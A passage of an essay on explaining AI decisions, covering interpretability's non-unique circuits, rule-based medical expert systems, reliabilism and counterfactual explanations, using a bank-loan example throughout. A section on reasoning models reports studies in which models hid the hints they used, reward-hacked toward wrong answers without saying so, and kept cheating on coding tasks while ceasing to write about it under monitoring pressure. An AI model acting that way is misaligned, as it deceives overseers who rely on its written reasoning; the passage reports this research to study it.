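The main argument for opening models is that looking inside can settle which mechanism a model uses, which testing from outside cannot do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation pick out only one explanation. They trained small networks on logical functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

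An imaginary network with four internal units shows the problem. The output unit adds up P − Q + R + S and gives 1 if the total is at least 1:

| Inputs | P: at least one is 1 | Q: both are 1 | R: only the first is 1 | S: only the second is 1 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

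If a researcher deletes R and S, P − Q still gives the right answer for all four inputs, so she could report that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". If a colleague deletes P and Q instead, R + S also works, so the colleague could report that the network checks for "only the first, or only the second". A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. Here, 6 of the 15 possible selections of units are circuits that reproduce XOR perfectly.

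In this case a fuller description would settle the disagreement, because the network has two routes and either is enough. But researchers can also disagree about what a single unit does. If a unit adds two binary inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts 1 and above as "on" will say it detects whether at least one input is 1, while someone who counts only 2 as "on" will say it detects whether both are.

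Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit in a network that computed XOR with two layers of three units, and found 85 that worked perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's units could be read as a consistent set of logical operations in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 ways to place the two algorithms, and all of them passed every test in which the researchers replaced activations and compared the output with what the algorithm predicted.

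The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations found by the first approach from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four functions.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and only place it in different parts of the network. If one unit copies another, it hardly matters which one a researcher names. The networks were also tiny. The problem might be less severe in a language model trained on a huge variety of text, but Méloux and colleagues say that somebody would have to show why it goes away.

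Some people may not mind having several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to control a network could likewise accept any account that correctly predicts the effect of her changes. That is reasonable as long as the accounts agree about the change she wants to make. In the four-unit network, someone who believed that only P and Q mattered would wrongly expect the network to fail without them.

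### A translation that does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more basic problem. To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's steps and back. She can then change a step, translate the change into activations and see whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as she likes, she can match any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

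- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

They think these are reasonable for language models, though the second and third can fail in some networks.

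Box C shows that such a match can occur even when a model doesn't do the claimed computation. It finds an applicant's row in a table and never subtracts anything, but someone could still claim that it doubles the debt and subtracts it from the income. Her mapping takes the row number and looks up the income and debt it stands for. If she wants to change the doubled debt from 40 to 20, the mapping calculates the new score, which is high enough for approval, and switches Box C to a row that contains "approve". Box C then prints "approve", as the claim predicts. The test succeeds every time because the mapping does the subtraction and picks a row with the matching answer.

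Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. In one task, models had to finish sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched language models that still had random weights and could not do the task. These models didn't even satisfy the fifth assumption. With a linear mapping, the match became nearly perfect only as a model learned the task.

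One reply is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers already use linear ones, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be, and think researchers should decide case by case.

A better reply is that the mapping must predict the results of interventions that nobody used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' mapping did badly on sentences with names missing from its training examples. This requirement would not rule out every empty match, since some of their mappings worked on new examples of the kind they were trained on. The new cases must differ enough from the training examples that a mapping can't succeed by memorising. Researchers can also fix the mapping before they know which intervention they want to explain. The researchers who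 swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude had done this, so their mapping could not have supplied the new answer.

### Whether to look for mechanisms at all

Some critics think the project would fail even with better criteria. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, say that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a mistaken foundational assumption. They object to looking for mechanisms in systems this complex. Some successful sciences do without such detail; weather forecasters, for example, use temperature and pressure and do not track molecules.

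Lillicrap and Kording point out a weakness in the comparison with gases when they discuss brains. The atoms of a gas are alike and soon lose any trace of their past, so an average describes them well, but each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime's experience. The units of a trained network also differ from one another, and averaging over them could hide what a researcher wants to know.

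A description of a mechanism does not have to go down to the smallest parts. The textbook account of the 6502 processor describes registers and an adder and mostly ignores individual transistors. Researchers who study features in language models are looking for parts of a similar intermediate size. Their work has explained how Claude adds two numbers, but it leaves out most of what the model does.

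Neel Nanda, who led the study of the clock network and now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is a more sympathetic critic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he doubts that current kinds of research will produce a highly reliable way to check whether a system far more capable than people is safe. He has the same doubt about tests from outside, because a capable enough system could get around them. According to a summary of his reasons, interpretability methods also make errors, researchers have no known correct answer to compare the results with, and it is hard to prove that a model contains no deception.

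Proving that something is absent is probably the hardest of these. Sparse autoencoders missed most of the features in the test with artificial data. If a search with a tool like that found no sign of deception, the most likely explanation might be that the tool had missed it.

Nanda still wants to invest in interpretability, as one of several defences. How much it adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests and an internal check each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models. If the failures are independent, only 4 per cent get past both, but if both miss the same models, 20 per cent do. An internal check is therefore useful even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, provided the two usually miss different models.

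Nanda's team has given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, as he explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). It now chooses tasks that stand in for a safety goal and that researchers can measure on existing models. He drew on Anthropic research into whether Claude could tell that people were testing it, in which simply adding a pattern to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective.

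Practical tests protect researchers from accepting an explanation just because it sounds plausible. But they measure usefulness, and a method can be useful without explaining anything. A probe that detects harmful requests may be worth having even if nobody knows what it responds to. The change of direction is a sensible use of a safety team's time, but it leaves open how much anyone can understand about a model.

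Supporters of deeper research answer that it has uses besides guaranteeing safety. Amodei points out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable. He also mentions models that predict the structure of proteins and DNA sequences well but give biologists little insight, and says recent research shows that interpretability can help people understand the patterns these models have found. A biologist could test such a pattern in a laboratory, so the method wouldn't have to be highly reliable to be worth using, whereas someone deciding whether a powerful system is deceptive may not get a second chance to check.

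### What a description has to do

The disagreements above are partly about what an explanation is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers' continuing help to clarify such concepts. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers a detailed set of standards for judging explanations, partly because two groups had published apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model, and there were no agreed criteria for choosing between them.

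They set four conditions that any mechanistic explanation must meet. Some of the descriptions people have given of models and networks fail them:

| The explanation must | A description that fails |
|---|---|
| Be about the network itself | An account of which websites a chatbot searched |
| Refer to real things inside it | A simple formula that LIME has fitted to its outputs |
| Give a continuous chain of causes leading to the output | A probe showing that some information is present |
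| Make predictions that could turn out false | The remark that a network's knowledge is spread over many connections |

Several explanations may still pass, as they did for XOR. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then compare them by qualities such as accuracy, simplicity and success with new data. Simplicity alone is not enough, because different measures of it can rank explanations differently, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

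A more useful standard is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can improve it with a small change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this using the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this quantity. If we use logarithms to base 2 and measure complexity in bits, a new exception that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. This discourages researchers from rescuing a bad account by adding an exception whenever it fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that explanations based on sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary, since researchers can always add more features.

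The method they find most promising, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about how well a model performs. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without weakening the guarantee. Suppose the bank wants proof that its program follows the published lending rule. Without an explanation, an engineer would have to run the program on all 4,040,100 applications. If the program is Box A, she can show from the code that it never reads the postcode, and then 40,401 runs are enough. If it is Box B, that explanation is false, because one line reads the postcode, so it gives her no proof. If it is Box C, she has to check every row even if she knows how the program works.

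This comes close to what people want from understanding, because an explanation scores well only if it is true and makes the system easier to predict. However, nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations that cover many behaviours, and eventually general laws about networks. They compare listing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved or live together. By this standard the field has made little progress, because researchers mostly explain one circuit at a time. But an explanation can be good without being general. The clock account covers a single small network, and it would still be good if no other network used clocks.

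The account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 also does fairly well. The researchers checked it by changing the original model, and it also held up in text that wasn't obviously about addition. The supposed Donkey Kong transistor came from an equally real intervention, but Jonas and Kording expected to learn little from it about a fourth game.

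## Explanation as justification

The applicant who earned 50 and owed 20 can ask the bank two questions about its refusal. If she asks what caused it, the answer is the steps the program took, such as Box A's subtraction, which gave her a score of 10 when she needed 20. If she asks why anyone should accept it, the bank has to show that people who score 10 often fail to repay, which those steps don't show. Suppose that 300 of the last 1,000 borrowers with that score defaulted, and that the bank loses money when more than 100 in 1,000 do. That would be a good reason to refuse her, and an equally good one if the program were Box C, which doesn't subtract.

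A cause can also come without a justification. Perhaps somebody set the pass mark at 20 because it was a round number. A complete account of Box A would include the pass mark and how the program uses it, but no reason for choosing that number.

People who want an explanation to justify an output disagree about whether it should provide evidence that the program is reliable or reasons that bear on the particular case. Programmers faced the difference between an output's causes and the grounds for accepting it long before neural networks were common, because early medical programs could describe everything they did without giving doctors a reason to agree.

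### Rules without reasons

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. It used several hundred if-then rules that its developers wrote with medical experts. One rule covered patients with bacterial meningitis who were taking corticosteroids. If the evidence about the cause was only circumstantial, the rule assigned *E. coli* a strength of 0.4 and another species a strength of 0.2, where 1 meant certainty.

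MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for finding bugs. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes a command that displayed the rule MYCIN was considering, written in the programming language LISP. The team thought the same rules in English would give doctors "a partial justification" for the questions MYCIN asked. A doctor could then respond to a question by typing WHY, and MYCIN would look up which rule needed the information and what that rule would conclude.

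Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient's defences against infection are weak. The doctor types WHY three times. MYCIN replies first that the answer will help determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed, then that this will help determine whether he has received corticosteroids, and finally that this will help identify the bacteria. These replies accurately describe what the program is doing, but they don't show that its rules are any good.

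Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained no record of this reason. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a similar gap. MYCIN correctly recommended a combination of two antibiotics for a serious infection and could cite the rule it had used, but the rule didn't include the fact that the drugs strengthen each other's effect.

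The experts were sometimes no better at this than the program. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly working it out for the first time. Clancey didn't think this made them worse doctors. The steps that connect tetracycline with discoloured teeth are the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to go through them each time.

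He also noticed that a justification has no natural end. Someone could ask how tetracycline gets into bone, and then why those molecules bind together. Most people stop asking once they hear that the drug permanently discolors teeth, because they already accept that this is bad. A reason can also be satisfying without being true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited the explanation, but the sign still helps doctors diagnose the disease.

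### A program that kept its reasons

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares programs like these to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. He had worked on a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a poisonous one. In 1979 he asked medical students and junior doctors to run it and say aloud any questions they had. Some asked how it had calculated a number, and others didn't understand its questions. One asked why it proposed temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

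The program explained itself by translating its code into English. When someone asked how it checked for high calcium, it printed that if the level was above 10, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. It left out the medical reason, which is that high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and together they can set off a deadly disturbance of the heartbeat. The programmers had known this, but the program didn't need that information to run.

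Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a system that writes the advice program itself and keeps a record of how it did so. It starts with medical facts, mostly about what causes what, and with general principles about how to treat patients. To write the part that guards against poisoning, it works like this:

1. It finds a principle whose goal is to anticipate poisoning by a drug.
2. The principle directs it to search the medical facts for any condition that adds to a dangerous effect of the drug.
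3. For digitalis it finds two such conditions, high calcium and low potassium.
4. It writes an instruction for each: if the patient has the condition, reduce the dose, and otherwise leave the dose alone.
5. It breaks each instruction into smaller ones until only basic operations such as multiplication remain, and it stores the whole sequence.

If a doctor asks why the program needs a patient's potassium level, XPLAIN uses this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same tendency in the heart, which can lead to the deadly disturbance, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low.

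This answer justifies the step and also accurately explains why the program contains it, since XPLAIN added the step because of the medical fact. By contrast, when developers train a neural network, the learning algorithm changes a weight because the change reduces errors on the examples, and it need not use any fact about the heart. Better record-keeping would not recover medical reasons for the weights, because there may never have been any.

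XPLAIN also had gaps. Its developers supplied any numbers it needed, so it could justify reducing the dose but presumably not reducing it to 75 per cent rather than 70. It could not check the facts they supplied either, so if they had entered that bacteria eat glucose, it would have repeated that to doctors.

Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) gave up the idea that a justification is an objective record of why a rule is correct. People can find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change. He came to prefer a history of the rule's design that records what was wrong with the previous version. A bank could keep such a history for its pass mark. If the mark had been 15 until too many borrowers defaulted, the applicant would learn more from that than from a general remark about prudent lending.

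### Trusting a reliable process

Perhaps people can be justified in believing a model's output even when nobody can give the reasons for it. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a view they call computational reliabilism, that someone is justified in believing a computed result if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if its results are true most of the time. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who illustrated it with coffee. A good espresso from a bad machine is luck, but one from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, even if the person drinking it doesn't know how the machine works.

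Durán and Formanek were writing about scientific simulations, which go through far too many steps for anybody to check. The evidence that a simulation is reliable therefore has to come from outside it. They describe four sources of such evidence, and a bank could look for the same things:

| Source of evidence | What it involves | How a bank might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program carries out the intended mathematics, and comparing its results with the world | Confirm that the code doubles the debt, then compare scores with repayments |
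| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether differently built models give the same result | Build several models and see whether they refuse the same people |
| Track record | Looking at how well similar methods have worked before | Find out how other lenders have fared with the same kind of model |
| Expert knowledge | Having specialists assess the assumptions and results | Ask experienced loan officers to review a sample of decisions |

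Their example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing local populations connected by travel. Both gave nearly the same date for the epidemic's peak. The share of people infected was 5 to 10 per cent higher in the second, which was based on the assumption that people within each population mix evenly. A health official would have good reason to rely on the date of the peak, but less reason to rely on the number of cases.

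Durán and Formanek think expert opinion is weak evidence by itself and mathematical checks are stronger, but they have no way to measure how much each source adds. They also require more than Goldman, whose theory allows a person to be justified by a reliable process without having any grounds for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to be able to defend the checks they use, so the bank should have some reason to trust its repayment records, and some reason to trust that reason. They admit they can't say where this chain ends.

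Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, concede that the account doesn't specify how the sources fit together or for what range of cases they show a model to be reliable. The range can matter a great deal. One group of climate scientists trained a neural network to imitate a slower physical model. The network was highly accurate in tests, but it failed when the sea surface became more than 4 degrees warmer, because its training data included nothing like that. Its test results are therefore little evidence of its reliability for scientists who want to study a much warmer world.

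*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the view to machine learning and argues that a high test score isn't enough for reliability. Durán discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on a collection of more than 1,850 photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently not just memorised the pictures. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its classification of a suspect. A theory can predict accurately and still be wrong, as Ptolemy's was about how the planets move, and developers can raise a score by choosing the data and settings carefully. He therefore looks for evidence of reliability in scientific practice and in how researchers come to accept a method, as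 well as in technical performance.

Durán is right about the network, but the example makes reliabilism harder to apply. The view began by equating reliability with being right most of the time, and this network was usually right about the labels. The "criminals" in the photographs were people whom the police wanted or a court had convicted, so a high score meant that the network could match those records. To see that this falls short of detecting criminals, somebody has to look beyond the score and reason about what the labels mean and whether a face could reveal criminality.

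Medicine offers a better example of trusting something we don't understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it reduces pain and inflammation, and they still don't know exactly how lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. But they have evidence that these drugs help. London concludes that it would be a mistake to prefer a less accurate medical program because people can understand it.

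Doctors have also learned not to rely on a plausible mechanism. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. Two of these drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they increased deaths. In a randomized trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

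London's comparison works only if the evidence for a program is as good as the evidence for a drug. A drug trial tests what happens when doctors give the drug. Developers usually test a predictive program on old records, which show what happened to patients whose doctors weren't using it. The equivalent of a drug trial would be to let the program guide the care of randomly chosen patients and see whether they did better than the others.

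Reliability also leaves open who is answerable for a mistake. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that trust in colleagues lets scientists use work they can't check, but that such trust makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility. A program can't take responsibility, so scientists can only rely on it, and they do so blindly if it is opaque. A reliabilist could reply that the people who choose the program can take responsibility. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* assigns them that duty, arguing that they have to justify believing a system's results rather than assume the results are correct. That would give the loan applicant a person to complain to, but it doesn't fully answer Koskinen, because that person would be vouching for work that no one can follow.

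### Reasons from people and from machines

A loan officer can explain a refusal by saying that the applicant already owes too much, and people judge her decision by that reason without asking how her brain produced it. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that many critics of algorithms apply a double standard. These critics accept reasons from people but want machines to reveal their inner workings, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. The paper uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims and explaining it by how the parts are designed to work. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of the first kind are usually enough for human decisions, and that people should generally want the same kind from machines.

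Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their choices can be poor evidence of what caused them. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' claim that people aren't very transparent. It also suggests that asking models only for the kind of reasons people give would set a low standard.

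In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that people should sometimes demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. They apply the argument to automated transport, and a car accident shows why it might be reasonable. If a driver hits a cyclist and says that the sun was in her eyes, other people know from their own experience roughly what she could and couldn't see. They can't use that experience to guess what else a car's software would miss. The same software may also be running in 100,000 other cars, so its makers have to find the fault, and a reason like "it did not see the cyclist" isn't enough to locate it.

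The double standard is therefore easier to defend when an explanation is meant to help repair a model or predict its behavior than when it is meant to justify a single decision. An applicant who wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly can reasonably expect the same from a program as from a loan officer: a reason relevant to repaying a loan, and some assurance that the bank applies it to everyone.

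An applicant may not learn what justifies a bank's decision even if the bank publishes its whole scoring rule. Suppose the rule takes 5 points off the score of anyone who applies after midnight. She can use it to predict the bank's decisions without knowing why the time should matter. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish rules that are too complicated for anyone to inspect from rules that are easy to read but rest on statistical patterns that make no sense to the people they affect. Legal and technical requirements for explanation mostly address complexity, so a simple rule can meet them even if the people it affects can't make sense of it.

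Selbst and Barocas think that people also need to know why the rule is what it is. The reason often lies in how the developers built the model, including what they were trying to predict, which data they used and what alternatives they rejected, so Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document these choices. In the midnight example, the documents might show that late applicants really had defaulted more often, or that a faulty clock at one failing branch had stamped all its applications 1 a.m. XPLAIN produced something similar automatically, but only because it began with reasons. Documents about a trained model can explain why somebody included the time of day, but may not explain why the time of day predicts default.

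### The patients with asthma

The pneumonia study of the 1990s, in which a readable model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, is a good test for both versions of the view. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The records covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. The researchers measured accuracy by how often a model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the original study, the researchers chose a standard formula that adds up weighted facts, which scored 0.77, over a neural network that scored 0.86.

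The asthma pattern was real, because hospitals had put these patients straight into intensive care, but it did not show who could safely go home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 in 1,000 patients with asthma died after intensive care, and that 200 in 1,000 would have died at home. A model that predicts a risk of 5 per cent matches the records exactly, including those that researchers set aside for testing. A model that predicts 20 per cent would do worse on that test, although 20 per cent is the figure needed to decide who could safely stay at home.

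The researchers noticed the problem in the readable model's rules. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia can see that something is wrong and work out what. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model on the patients' records, using single facts and some pairs of facts. It scored about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest. It also learned that asthma was protective, as were chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because doctors had treated those patients more urgently too. Because each fact had its own curve, an expert could find the misleading ones and correct them.

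A reliabilist can say that the network was never reliable for the job. Durán and Formanek define validation by a model's intended use, and nobody had validated this one for sending patients home. That is correct, but much easier to say once somebody has spotted the difference between the two tasks. The researchers could have found the fault without opening the network by entering the same patient with and without asthma, the kind of check that Krishnan's case for outside testing relies on. But they would have needed a reason to try asthma out of dozens of facts about each patient. The kind of trial London's comparison calls for would also have exposed the fault, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home and died.

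Asking for reasons works better here, because no doctor would accept "This patient has asthma, so she can safely go home." But doctors judge a reason by what they already believe. They would also have been suspicious of a surprising pattern that was true, and most of them would have approved of the heartbeat drugs. They can also catch a bad reason only if the explanation includes it. If the program had sent the patient home because of her asthma but cited her youth and normal blood pressure, doctors would have accepted the decision.

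### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can produce reasons like that in any quantity. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer, so they appear to show the reasons behind each answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or hidden data that contained an answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned that influence.

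Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, which suggests the models weren't just being brief, and it often built an elaborate case for the hinted answer.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose it more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned this strategy in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers. Someone reading the reasoning to check whether training had gone wrong would almost certainly have missed the problem.

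These models are now old, and hints of this kind are an unusually hard test, because a model can copy an answer without any working. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which used more complicated hints. When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, the reasoning nearly always showed it doing so. Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of how it made a quick judgment, which a loan refusal or an opinion about a patient may well be.

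Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that they had penalised a reasoning model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong enough pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who reward a model for giving reasons people approve of could easily have the same effect unintentionally.

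A reason can sometimes justify a conclusion without having caused it. If a language model prints a valid proof, a mathematician can check each line without knowing how the model arrived at it. The proof justifies the theorem because everything it depends on is on the page. Most reasons for decisions leave out some of what they depend on. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one argument in each such pair had to be faulty, but a person who saw only one of them might have had no reason to doubt it.

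A reason can also be sound and still mislead. Suppose that the applicant who earns 50 and owes 20 lives in the postcode that Box B excludes, and that the program checks postcodes first, so it refuses her before calculating her score. The bank then tells her, truthfully, that her score is 10 and the pass mark is 20. That is a good reason to refuse her, and a loan officer following the published rule would have done the same. She accepts it, finds a better job, and comes back a year later with an income of 90 and the same debt. Her score is now 50, but Box B refuses her again because of her postcode.

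## Explanation by what would have changed the output

The bank could have avoided misleading this applicant by looking for a change to her application that would have secured approval. Any such change would have had to include a different postcode. People who favour counterfactual explanations think that telling an applicant what would have changed the decision can give her what she needs, even if nobody describes the steps inside the program.

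### Possible worlds and what-if questions

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis asked what makes it true that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. Nobody can check by looking, because kangaroos do have tails. Lewis ranked possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been, by how much they resemble the actual world. Roughly, the sentence is true if tailless kangaroos topple over in the worlds most like ours. In some possible worlds they get about on crutches, but those worlds differ from ours more than the missing tails require, so they don't count.

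"If she had earned 60, the bank would have approved her loan" works in the same way. Someone judging this claim should imagine that the applicant's income is higher while her debt, her postcode and the bank's program stay the same, and can ignore more remote possibilities, such as the bank also having gone bankrupt.

Lewis accepted that similarity between worlds is vague and depends on the conversation. He discussed W. V. Quine's example of Julius Caesar commanding an army in the Korean War. It can be correct to say either that Caesar would have used the atom bomb, if the speaker keeps the weapons of the 1950s fixed, or that he would have used catapults, if the speaker keeps Caesar's knowledge fixed.

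In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward held that an explanation has to help people answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. For example, a block slides down a frictionless 30-degree slope with an acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared. The formula, 9.8 times the sine of the angle, explains this partly because it also gives the acceleration on a 45-degree slope, 6.9. Saying that a bird is black because it is a raven and all ravens are black does not meet Woodward's requirement, because it does not show what would have made the bird another colour.

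The what-if questions have to be about interventions, which are changes to one thing that affect the outcome only through that thing. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

On Woodward's view, a single true counterfactual explains a little, and an explanation is deeper if it lets us answer more what-if questions. Telling the applicant that an income of 60 would have been enough answers one such question, while Box A's formula lets us answer 4,040,100. Woodward's theory therefore supports counterfactual explanations, but it gives no reason to offer only one or to consider only changes to the inputs.

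### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues think an explanation should serve the person who receives the decision. It should help her understand why the program reached it, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for her to get a better result in future. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the program's internal logic.

Wachter and colleagues borrow a condition from the theory of knowledge. They say that a fact explains someone's belief if the person would stop holding the belief when the fact was no longer true. By this test, her postcode helps explain why Box B refuses her, which is the right result. But her postcode doesn't justify the refusal, even though they introduce the test as a way of thinking about justifications.

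There are usually many changes that would alter a decision, so their method looks for the smallest. That requires a way to compare a change in income with a change in debt. They measure each change against how much the feature typically varies, using its median absolute deviation (MAD). Suppose five customers have these incomes and debts:

| | Values | Median | Distances from the median | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
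| Income | 30, 40, 50, 60, 90 | 50 | 20, 10, 0, 10, 40 | 10 |
| Debt | 12, 16, 20, 24, 40 | 20 | 8, 4, 0, 4, 20 | 4 |

The MAD is the median of the distances. One very rich customer barely affects it, and if the income of 90 were 900, it would still be 10. The distance between two applications is then

d = (change in income ÷ 10) + (change in debt ÷ 4)

with each change counted as positive. Under Box A's rule, an applicant who earns 50 and owes 20 needs 10 more points. She could earn 10 more, at a cost of 10 ÷ 10 = 1, or owe 5 less, at a cost of 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The higher income is therefore the nearer change.

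To find such changes in models too complicated to solve by hand, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered application, x′, that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original application, f(x′) is the program's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The number λ sets how heavily missing that score counts in the search. If λ is 0.01, the best answer is to raise our applicant's income by only 5, because getting closer to 20 would add more to the total than it removed. The best raise is 9.5 if λ is 0.1, and 9.95 if λ is 1. The search therefore keeps increasing λ until the score is close enough.

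Adding up the scaled changes without squaring them favours answers that alter few features, which are easier to explain to a customer. If the bank squared each scaled change first, the nearest answer would be to earn 6 more and owe 2 less, for a total of 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, compared with 1 for raising income alone.

The title of their paper includes the phrase "without opening the black box", which is true for the person who receives an explanation. The search usually relies on gradients, so the bank has to use the model's weights, but it doesn't need to know what any of them mean.

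### Law students and diabetes patients

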